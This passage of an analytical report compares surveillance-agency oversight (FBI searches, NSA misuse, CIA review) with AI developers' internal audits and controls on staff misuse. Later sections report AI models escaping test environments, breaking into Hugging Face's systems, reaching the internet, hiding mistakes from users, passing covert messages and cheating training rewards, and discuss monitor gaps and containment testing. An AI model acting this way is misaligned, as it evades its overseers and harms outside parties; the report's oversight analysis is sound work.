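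The programme has continued despite the violations and the law's expiry. Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reported that Section 702 lapsed at midnight on 12 June 2026, its first lapse since 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, the government may continue the programme for up to a year under court orders, which the court reportedly issued in March. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* says this period ends on 17 March 2027. It adds that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

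By late November Congress had not agreed on a renewal. The House passed a renewal bill in April that would add monthly reviews and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Clayton and other officials want a renewal before the new Democratic majority takes over in January, because they expect the Democrats to demand stronger warrant requirements, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

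### Which faults recurred in the FBI's national security letters

The FBI can also demand phone, bank and credit records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval. The Justice Department's Inspector General reported on these letters in 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2014, and together the reports show which faults were easy to fix.

For the first report, inspectors examined 293 letters from 2003 to 2005 and found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported. The entire FBI had reported only 26 over the same three years. The inspectors also found more than 700 "exigent letters", in which FBI staff asked phone companies for records immediately and promised that a subpoena or other legal demand would follow. Often there was no emergency, and in many cases nobody had asked for a subpoena.

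The FBI banned exigent letters, started work on a new system for tracking national security letters and set up a compliance office. In their second report, in 2008, the inspectors credited the FBI with significant progress. But that report covered letters from 2006, before the first report appeared, so it could not show whether the changes worked. The inspectors also found that the FBI's self-review had limits. The FBI had checked a tenth of its letters and found possible violations in about 9% of them, but inspectors who went through some of the same files found more that the FBI's reviewers had missed.

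In 2010 the third report described how casual the practice had become. Employees of the phone companies worked inside the FBI's offices, and agents sometimes asked them for records by email, in conversation or on a sticky note. Once people began to question the exigent letters, FBI officials issued 11 "blanket" letters to justify earlier requests. Anyone who checked only that the paperwork existed might have accepted these letters.

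The last report covered the years 2007 to 2009. By 2014 the FBI and the department had carried out 31 of the Inspector General's 41 recommendations, and compliance had improved. The worst practice had stopped, probably because a ban on one type of letter is easy to understand and check. Smaller faults persisted, such as errors in the letters, phone companies sending more information than the FBI had asked for, and inaccurate counts of the letters.

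Part of the improvement may have come from publicity rather than from specific remedies. The 2007 report caused a scandal in Congress, and agents who knew that inspectors would return had reason to be careful. The series was also slow. Its findings on letters from 2009 appeared five years later, too late to correct a fault while it was still doing harm.

### How the NSA discovered deliberate misuse

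In August 2013 the Washington Post published an internal NSA audit that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. The audit counted 2,776 violations of privacy rules or court orders, most of them accidental, in the year to March 2012 at the agency's headquarters and nearby sites alone. The Post also described a 2008 accident from a separate internal review. A programming error had confused 202, the telephone code for Washington, with 20, the code for Egypt, so the system intercepted calls from Washington.

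The count of 2,776 is a poor measure of staff misconduct. A single software fault can affect many people and count as one incident, and an agency that looks harder for faults will report more of them. A month later, the NSA's Inspector General, George Ellard, gave a more useful answer in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about intentional abuse. Ellard described 12 proven cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance tools.

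Many of the cases involved lovers or spouses. One woman looked into a foreign phone number she had found in her husband's phone because she suspected him of an affair. On his first day with access to the system, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. Another man listened to foreign women's calls over about five years.

An audit of searches caught the man with the six addresses, but several of the others were discovered because they confessed, sometimes during a lie-detector test to keep a security clearance. The man who listened for years was exposed when one of the women told a government employee that she suspected him. The NSA recorded and reviewed searches throughout this period, so these cases suggest that a reviewer can easily overlook one improper search by somebody whose job is to search. Nobody knows what share of misuse the audits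 caught, because some cases may have remained hidden.

The sanctions were uneven. The agency's penalties included demotion, loss of pay and written reprimands, but several people resigned or retired before it could discipline them. The Inspector General referred a number of cases to the Justice Department, but the letter reports no prosecutions. In the deterrence model, uneven sanctions lower the chance that detection leads to a serious penalty.

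It is also hard to say what the two documents changed. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but more in reaction to Snowden's disclosure of the programme than to the 12 cases. The agency has not published a later count of deliberate misuse, so it is unclear whether misuse became rarer. The agency has also been slow to add preventive controls. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes an Inspector General's report that found the agency had not finished a system for preventing improper searches for Americans.

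### What a review changed when leaders had approved the programme

The CIA's programme to detain and interrogate terrorism suspects was not surveillance, but it shows what an inspector can achieve when the organisation's leaders have authorised the conduct under review. Justice Department lawyers approved a list of harsh methods, including waterboarding, in August 2002. The CIA's Inspector General, John Helgerson, completed a secret review of the programme in May 2004.

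Some of the conduct Helgerson found broke the CIA's own rules, such as interrogators threatening one prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. Other findings concerned authorised methods. Interrogators had waterboarded one prisoner 183 times, using a technique that differed from the one the legal opinion described. Helgerson also warned that the programme's legal basis was uncertain, and found it hard to establish whether the harsh methods had produced intelligence that other methods would not have.

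Within weeks the CIA's director, George Tenet, suspended the harsh interrogation methods. The agency then sought new legal advice, tightened its medical and approval procedures and resumed some of the methods later that year. In 2005 the Justice Department issued new opinions that again found them lawful. The review led to closer control of how interrogators used the methods but did not reverse the leadership's decision to use them.

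The CIA last used waterboarding in March 2003, more than a year before Helgerson finished his report, so the report cannot have ended the practice. Later restrictions had other causes too. The press revealed the secret prisons in 2005, Congress passed a law on the treatment of detainees that December, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the Geneva Conventions' minimum protections applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. President Obama ended the programme in January 2009, seven months before most of the report became public.

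An auditor who compares conduct with the rules will catch people who break them, such as the interrogator with the power drill. Finding that the rules themselves are wrong is harder, and getting the people who wrote them to agree is harder still.

### How the remedies compare

The FBI's searches are the best case for comparing remedies, because the Bureau tried several and somebody measured the results.

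| Remedy | Where the FBI used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Admonition | Court findings of 2018 and 2020 | Serious violations continued into 2021 |
| Retraining | New guidance and training in 2019 | Serious violations continued into 2021 |
| Changed default | Section 702 data excluded unless chosen, 2021 | Searches fell sharply within months |
| Required approval | Batch jobs, from 2021 | Improper searches in batch jobs almost disappeared |
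| Loss of access | Six negligent employees, from 2023 | No second finding of negligence |

Criticism did little by itself, although it may have been necessary. The FBI made its most effective changes after the court had criticised it repeatedly, and some of those changes followed direct orders from the Justice Department's leaders.

The effect of retraining is difficult to judge. The 2019 training failed, at least on its own, partly because the FBI and the department's lawyers did not yet agree on what the rule meant. The later training came with written examples of proper and improper searches, and the lawyers reported that staff understood the rule better afterwards. Training can plausibly help people who misunderstand a rule, but it would not have prevented searches that staff did not know they were running. It probably would not have stopped the man at the NSA who looked up his former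 girlfriend either, since he presumably already knew it was wrong.

The evidence is strongest for the changed default, because the fall was immediate and very large. The change also did not depend on anyone's honesty or memory. However, a default stops only accidental searches, and someone who wants to search for a former partner can still tick the box.

Approval worked well for batch jobs. The lawyers had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to these jobs between 2019 and 2021, but they found two after September 2023, when every batch job needed approval. Agents also ran fewer batch jobs, 5 in the spring of 2025 compared with 51 in the spring of 2022, probably partly because some agents decided that the form was not worth filling in.

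The effect of requiring approval depends on who gives it and how carefully. National security letters already needed a senior official's signature when the inspectors found so many faults in them, and some of the FBI's field lawyers told the inspectors they hesitated to challenge their managers. By contrast, Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, sent some sensitive search requests back for changes and refused a few (two or three, according to one witness). Some requests waited for weeks or months. The FBI kept no record of the refusals, so an auditor cannot see which searches the control prevented. It rejected the Inspector General's advice to start keeping one, saying this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

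Critics want a judge to approve the searches instead. In 2024 the House of Representatives came within one vote of requiring a warrant. Just Security argues that warrants would let the FBI remove several layers of internal review, and that agents would have less to fear because a weak application would only be refused. The government used to object that the courts could not handle the number of applications, but that objection is much weaker at 7,413 searches a year than at 200,000.

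Written reasons support all the other remedies. The drop-down list did not work well because staff could choose an answer without thinking. After the FBI required free text, some staff still found ways to read the results without entering a reason. A change in September 2023 made them write the reason before running the search. One field office asks for a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every search, including those about foreigners. Its lawyers say the burden is reasonable, and its agents like having proof that somebody approved their searches.

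Taking away access is the only remedy that reliably stops a particular person, at least on that system. The FBI suspended the access of all six employees it found negligent until they had completed more training. None had been found negligent again by the time the Inspector General's staff interviewed those involved, but six people are too few to show much. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, claims that staff lose access immediately after any incident, pending a review. However, the Inspector General found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it, for example after a typing error.

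### What AI developers can and cannot copy

Changing a default is the easiest of these remedies to copy. A developer could give every employee the version of a model with its safeguards on, unless the employee deliberately switches them off for one task and a limited time. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for eleven months on a setting meant only for internal use, much as FBI agents searched Section 702 data because the system included it automatically. A safer default might have prevented both problems. It would not stop an engineer who has a legitimate reason to use a helpful-only model but plans to misuse the results.

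Approving and auditing every use is realistic only where use is rare. Justice Department lawyers audited 9,089 searches in a year, about 175 a week. A developer might be able to approve and audit every request to use a helpful-only model, or to run an agent without permission checks on a sensitive cluster, but it could not have a lawyer read a million ordinary sessions a week. An FBI search is also a short, clearly defined act that a reviewer can compare with a written legal standard, whereas a session with a coding agent may last hours and contain thousands of actions.

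The FBI's filter suggests that a developer's auditors should also look for ways of using a model that nobody has classified as use, such as through a test platform or an old access key, because a compliance rate of 99% covers only what the system records. They could sit beside staff as they work, as the department's lawyers did. They should also measure whether honest staff are using the tools less. If safety researchers avoid a helpful-only model because its forms are tedious or they fear an investigation, the company will know less about what the model can do.

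The pressure behind these reforms is much harder to copy. The surveillance court can refuse to approve the FBI's procedures, and the Justice Department's lawyers must report to the court every violation they discover. Congress can rewrite the law or let it expire. The department's Inspector General works under a statute and publishes reports that embarrass senior officials. When Dan Bongino, Abbate's successor as deputy director, declined an interview for the 2025 review, the Inspector General's office considered compelling his testimony but decided it did not need to. A company's auditor normally has only the access and authority that the company grants.

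Despite that pressure, almost three years passed between the court's ruling of October 2018 and the new default. Changing the setting was probably a small job for the FBI's programmers. An AI developer could make a similar change in days if its managers wanted to, but its internal auditor could not ask a court to order the change if they did not.

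## What AI developers changed after findings

An internal auditor can recommend a change, but the people who run the system have to make it. AI developers announced many changes in the second half of 2026, mostly because their models, not their staff, had broken rules. Some of these changes also make it harder for staff to misuse the tools. The companies have published much more about what they changed than about whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

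### From a finding to a changed practice

Suppose an audit finds that 40 people at a developer can use a helpful-only model, and that 12 of them finished the work they needed it for months ago. As far as the auditors can tell, nobody has misused the model yet. Fixing the fault properly takes six steps:

1. The company names one person as the owner of the fix, for instance the head of the team that runs the model.
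2. The owner gets a deadline, say a week to remove the 12 people's access and a month to change the system.
3. The owner changes the default, so that access ends after 30 days unless the user applies again.
4. Someone outside the team tests the fix by trying to use the model with an expired account and with an old access key.
5. Auditors return after three months, count the people who have access they do not need, and check whether anyone has moved to another unrestricted system.
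6. If the owner misses the deadline, the whole team loses access until the fix is ready.

The new default matters more than removing the 12 people's access. Without it, if four more people a month finished their work and kept their access, there would be 12 again after three months. Auditors who checked the day after the removal would not have found this problem.

Companies often mark a finding closed when its owner reports that the work is done, but the problem can easily continue after that. The owner may have sent everyone a reminder of the rule, which did little by itself at the FBI, or may have removed the accounts without cancelling a key that several people share. Owners have an interest in closing their own findings, so it is safer to let only the tester or the auditors close them.

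Even a follow-up audit can mislead if it only counts cases. Suppose a company screens 25% of sessions in one quarter and reviewers find eight cases of misuse, then it screens 5% in the next quarter and they find two. If reviewers recognise all the misuse in the sessions they screen, the estimated total has risen from 32 cases to 40. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the drop from eight to two is not evidence of improvement.

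A company can also quietly stop reviewing access after promising to do so. In November 2014 the press reported that employees of the ride-hailing company Uber had improperly looked at riders' personal data. Uber replied that it had a strict policy against this and that data security specialists continually monitored and audited access. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive consumers, disputed the monitoring claim in a complaint it announced in August 2017.

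According to the complaint, Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014 but did not design or staff it to review access by thousands of workers. Uber stopped using the system in about August 2015 and began developing another. From then until May 2016, it did not promptly follow up on alerts. For roughly the first six months, it monitored only access to the accounts of certain high-profile users, such as its own executives. For other accounts, it relied on employees to report one another.

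In December 2014, Uber had a policy, a public commitment and a system for monitoring how its staff used data, but it stopped using the system after about eight months. The timing is consistent with review lapsing as public attention faded, but the FTC's complaint does not establish why Uber stopped. Uber settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to regular outside assessments of its privacy programme for 20 years. The FTC examined how Uber monitored its staff rather than how often they misused data, so nobody knows whether improper searches increased when the monitoring stopped.

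### Unauthorised changes to Grok

Staff can also misuse their control over a public product. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, follows standing instructions, called a system prompt, that the company can change at any time. In February 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt to make Grok ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump had spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineering lead, blamed a rogue employee and said the company had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

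Three months later, xAI said that somebody had again changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, in the early hours of 14 May (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*). Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Users noticed again, and the chatbot returned to normal after a few hours.

xAI said that the person had circumvented its existing review process, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Besides reversing the change, xAI this time promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

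Reversing the February change restored the old text but did not stop the next person from editing it. The checks that xAI promised in May were meant to do that. But heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how somebody had obtained such extensive access or why nobody had noticed at first. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the new checks block the route that person used. Publishing the prompts lets anyone look for suspicious instructions, provided that Grok runs the published version.

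Grok also expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI attributed this to the May change as well. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed an update to the code around the chatbot and did not claim that anyone had acted without permission. The fault xAI described in February recurred once, in May, and the company does not appear to have reported another case since.

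All of this comes from xAI's own account, including the claim that the employees acted without approval. xAI has not published the number of unauthorised changes its new checks have blocked, or any test of those checks. It could test them with little effort by having a trusted engineer try to change the prompt without a reviewer.

### Anthropic's measures of August 2026

Anthropic announced changes on 31 August 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own, while it added protections. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

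By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk training environments stayed closed until somebody could review them by hand. Others needed an updated version of the classifier that blocks escape attempts. A pause like this gives the people who want to resume the work a strong reason to finish the fix.

Anthropic had tried something similar in April. To put security ahead of other work, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and Anthropic says that most had done so by early summer. As part of this effort, the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. This change probably does the most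 to limit staff misuse, but Anthropic has not said how many accounts it removed or how many remain.

The same month, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month to repair them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before the company used it again.

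Some flawed training environments still stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed the monitor's correct flags as false alarms. A reviewer could also wrongly dismiss a flag on an engineer's search for a browser flaw. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing flags in training environments. It could measure the problem by giving a random sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer. If that reviewer found 3 real cases in a sample of 100 from 1,000 dismissed flags, about 30 of the 1,000 were probably real.

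The August post also describes wider offline monitoring and new controls on how employees run agents. The next table compares these measures with gaps Anthropic had admitted in its risk reports and updates.

| Admitted gap | Measure by 31 August | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic screened much of its agents' activity at a rate of only 0.2% | It extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents | The new screening rates |
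| Monitoring did not cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters | The same extension | Whether it now covers them |
| Staff could run agents with weaker safeguards through old instructions or settings | Anthropic was building controls to prevent this from happening by accident | When the controls would be ready, and how they treat deliberate use |
| Simple ways existed to disable the monitoring | The post describes none | Whether those ways still work |
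| A second filter discarded some correct flags | The post describes none for this filter | How many real cases reach a reviewer |

The extension came after the period that the August risk report covers, so it may have closed the second gap. But "most" can still leave out the engineers with the broadest permissions.

The controls on agents, like the FBI's changed default, are meant to prevent accidents, such as the deletion of computing jobs on Anthropic's cluster. They would stop an employee who wants weaker safeguards for a forbidden purpose only if they blocked the request or required a second person's approval, and Anthropic has not said that they do either.

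These measures are self-reported. Anthropic later ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. Models had exploited various faults in their test environments, but the company found no case in which this compromised an outside system. Anthropic does not appear to have published a similar measurement of what employees did before and after the changes, and it has deferred further details of its security work to its next risk report.

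In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels in which employees discussed sensitive details of models, according to a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. If outsiders can read those channels, Slack is an even worse place to report suspicions about a colleague.

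### How OpenAI handles employees' concerns

OpenAI has separate procedures for concerns about models and concerns about people. It introduced the procedure for models in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, posted on 16 September 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe this procedure as a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

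Any OpenAI employee can report a case in which a model may have behaved against the company's intentions, according to Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards*. The safety and alignment department investigates and decides whether to disclose the case. Each case goes into one of three tracks: ready for disclosure, minor investigation or larger investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations may take longer because OpenAI may have legal and security obligations to those organisations. OpenAI says it will lean towards publishing when a case's importance is unclear.

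Outside reporting helped prompt OpenAI to promise criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a disused German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI first replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

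OpenAI published six cases with the framework, the earliest from October 2025. In several, models had hidden mistakes from users or used websites to pass information to one another. The company warned that the cases do not show how often such behavior occurs. A company could also disclose every finding on time without fixing the causes.

An employee who suspected a colleague of selling browser flaws would need to report it under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The policy covers possible breaches of the law or company policy and serious safety risks, and it forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. Since April 2024, employees have also had a 24-hour anonymous reporting line. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reported violations. It does not appear to have published how many reports concern the misuse of internal models,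 or what came of those reports.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say no new safeguards followed. DT Next carried this account from The New York Times.

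The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, which makes the account stronger than one based on memory alone. But the employees are anonymous, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. His published reply does not explain why the executives rejected these particular warnings.

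In terms of the six steps, the employees' concern had no deadline, although the release did. According to the same article, other workers asked about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used for day-to-day safety, and two employees said that managers dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. An outside researcher, Patrick Wardle, reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through the official programme, but his report made no progress until he contacted people he knew at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw.

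ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI has admitted early signs of trouble "could have triggered an earlier response". Its agents had been using a tool for downloading software as a message board, so heavily that the tool stopped working. Security staff investigated and locked the tool down, but the company did not yet understand the full scale of what was happening. In the following days and weeks, OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity test during which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

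The outage is an example of a finding that looked resolved before it was. Somebody had investigated it and made a change, and the tool was presumably working again. But OpenAI still needed to know why the agents had used the tool that way and whether they would try something else.

### Testing the new safeguards

After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tested it by replaying the recorded activity from the incident with the new safeguards switched on. This is more than most developers have reported doing. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

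This test result gives some support to the two employees, because it suggests that better monitoring could have stopped the attack. It is weaker evidence that the new system will catch the next attack, since OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what this one looked like. In a harder test, people who had not built the monitors would plan an attack without telling the builders its details.

A real incident in September provided a more independent check of the monitoring. A model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the containment had failed, and OpenAI searched its records and found other undetected cases of unauthorised internet access. The company paused training of its most advanced models. It is unclear how many of the missed cases happened after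 the new monitoring began.

OpenAI then rebuilt the containment and had its strongest models try to break it. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post of 23 October, the models looked for ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Testing before training resumes is the right order, since a fault is much easier to repair while nothing depends on the system. The company has since said it tests the containment continuously.

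OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of everyday internal use. Earlier in 2026, it said it monitored all standard deployments of its internal coding agents. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This should include agents with unusual settings, which "standard" may have excluded. OpenAI did not promise to monitor every conversation without tools, such as one in which an employee asks a helpful-only model about pathogens.

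All the published results concern misbehavior by models. OpenAI could run a similar replay to look for staff misuse. The queries about executives' meetings that prosecutors attribute to Abdulrahman Alfozan would be a hard test case.

### Access that stayed open

Some employees had warned OpenAI about its security long before the Hugging Face attack. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One complaint was that most of the company's code was in one place, so anybody with access to it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about the risk of Chinese infiltration, which he shared with some board members after a hacker broke into the company.

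Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. An audit's approval in January could therefore be weak evidence that a tool was still secure in June. OpenAI could require a new check after every significant change, as Anthropic did for its repaired training environments.

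OpenAI says it now reviews internal tools regularly, has restricted access to sensitive work, and keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, under strict limits. It disputes the suggestion that it neglected security. Reuters' sources say Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, recently took charge of securing the internal systems, and that in August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to that work. By then, at least three and a half years had passed since the first warnings.

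On 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment on the employees' complaints, OpenAI announced another round of security work. It said it would bring in Cathedral, the company that had claimed to have hacked Anthropic. An outside team can test whether old routes into the systems still work, but neither OpenAI nor Reuters has said how many employees can see work they do not need.

### Whether employees will keep reporting

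About two weeks after publishing its reporting framework, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it examined the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

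OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

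The dismissals could discourage reporting in either case, because people's willingness to report depends on what they think will happen to them afterwards. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, because an employee who knew them could not easily claim to have misunderstood. Comparing the number of reports before and after October would give some idea of the dismissals' effect on reporting, though the number of incidents also changed.

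Wang also writes in the letter that she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again. OpenAI has not published its own version of these events. If hers is accurate, an access permission with an expiry date would have prevented the mistake without anyone having to remember her request.

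## Who does the auditing, and what happens when leaders are the subject

Employees who warn executives about a weak control, as two did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, depend on those executives to act. An internal audit unit checks the company's controls and can bypass the executives by reporting to the board, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This can work well when the auditors are examining an engineer, but when they are examining the chief executive, much more depends on who chose the board, who pays the auditors and who holds the logs.

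### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association, divides responsibility for risk among three "lines" in its *Three Lines Model* (2020). The people who do the work also run most of the controls on it. Specialists in security, compliance and risk advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit checks both groups and answers to the board. At an AI developer, the division might look like this for a helpful-only model:

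| Line | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First | The team that runs the model | Grants access, keeps the log and closes expired accounts |
| Second | Security, compliance and risk staff | Set the conditions for access, review use and challenge exceptions |
| Third | Internal audit | Tests whether the log is complete and whether reviewers catch planted misuse |

A usage-review team, which reads the sessions that a monitor has flagged, belongs with the security and compliance staff. If it reports to the managers whose staff it reviews, it is in effect part of the team that runs the model, and its head may have to accuse somebody whose work the department needs. Wherever it reports, the usage-review team is not internal audit, because reading flagged sessions every week is itself a control. If internal auditors did the reading, nobody independent would be left to check how well they did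 it.

The three lines model has a poor record in British banking. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after banks rigged a key interest rate, concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities had blurred, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. A reviewer at an AI developer could similarly lack the status to challenge a star researcher.

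### Schuett's case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for such a unit in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). He expects four benefits. Auditors can find risk controls that don't work, and they can give the board a more accurate picture than it gets from managers, who have reason to describe their own work favourably. An audit function also signals that the company follows good corporate practice, and it gives employees who want to report wrongdoing someone to approach outside their chain of command.

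A better-informed board is the most important of these benefits for addressing staff misuse, because directors rarely see logs themselves. The signal is the least reassuring, because a company would benefit from it even if its auditors never found anything.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit costs money and slows work down, and that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits he lists. He says the benefits also depend on whether the auditors are able and willing to find fault. He regards internal audit as one extra layer of defence that will not be enough on its own.

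### What to audit, and who should do it

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) goes through the practical choices that Schuett's proposal leaves to companies. It compares the options by argument and by analogy with other industries, so it does not show how any option has performed at an AI developer.

Auditors can examine the AI model, the systems around it or the people who make decisions about it. An audit of the model might test whether it reliably refuses dangerous requests. The results go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around refusals. An audit of the systems covers access limits, logging, monitoring and incident response. These change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills needed. An audit of governance checks whether the right people make decisions with the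 right information. It is the cheapest of the three, but a company can pass it even if its controls fail in practice. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written incident policies in 2017, but it failed to fix known software flaws that attackers then exploited.

Staff misuse falls mainly under the systems audit, but it may never be audited because auditors normally start with the risks the company ranks highest. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the ranking with an invented risk register, in which misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8 and theft of model weights by a foreign state scores 15. The three audits in their sample plan take 280 working days in total and cover capability tests, safety filters and incident response. Staff misuse could easily rank low at a real company too, since a company that rarely looks for it will record few cases. The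 board approves the audit plan, so directors could insist on an audit of staff use whatever the risk's score.

The next choice is between the company's own auditors and an outside firm. Internal auditors know how teams actually work, and they can read sensitive material without it leaving the company's systems. But people outside the company may doubt that its own staff can audit it impartially. Auditors who used to be engineers there may also have to judge controls they built, so they need a waiting period before auditing their old team.

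An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent than an in-house team. But it knows less about the company's systems, needs access to sensitive information, and may soften its findings if it hopes to sell the company other services. Companies can change who does the audit as they grow. The British online bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, later used a mix of outside and in-house auditors, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

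For AI developers, Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The specialists need not see everything. When METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions. This approach is reasonable for examining how a model behaves, but much weaker for examining how people behave, because a person under suspicion may be supplying the answers.

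### How often to audit, and what the auditors may read

Most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between one annual audit and the next. More frequent audits would keep up with new models, but each takes weeks of interviews and document requests, and much of that work falls on the safety and security staff who run the controls. When something unexpected happens, a company can order a narrower review that takes six to eight weeks. It can also automate some checks, such as a nightly comparison of who has helpful-only access with who still needs it, but someone must then check that the automation works.

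Gomez and colleagues recommend yearly audits of governance and other slow-changing matters, more frequent audits where risks change quickly, and continuous checks on systems. They consider the annual audit's predictability an advantage because teams can plan for it. But the municipal audits in Puerto Rico suggest that predictability is a drawback when auditing for staff misuse, so a company could keep the yearly schedule and add a few audits on randomly chosen dates.

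Access to logs involves the hardest trade-off. From policies and organisation charts alone, auditors can confirm only that the company intends to log helpful-only use. With the technical documentation, they can also judge whether the logging system is well designed. They need interviews and incident records to learn whether people switch logging off under pressure, and they need the logs themselves to find out what the system missed. Professional standards let auditors give "limited assurance" when they have seen too little for a firm conclusion, and without log access, an honest report on staff use could offer no more than that.

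However, giving more people access to the logs increases the risk that someone will steal from them. Gomez and colleagues suggest isolated rooms, time limits and a record of everything the auditor opens. OpenAI has applied similar limits to outsiders. It let Apollo Research look for signs of scheming in the internal reasoning of two of its models, but only for a limited period and at a limited rate. These precautions seem well suited to staff logs, because an auditor usually needs a sample rather than a full copy.

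### The Gujarat experiment

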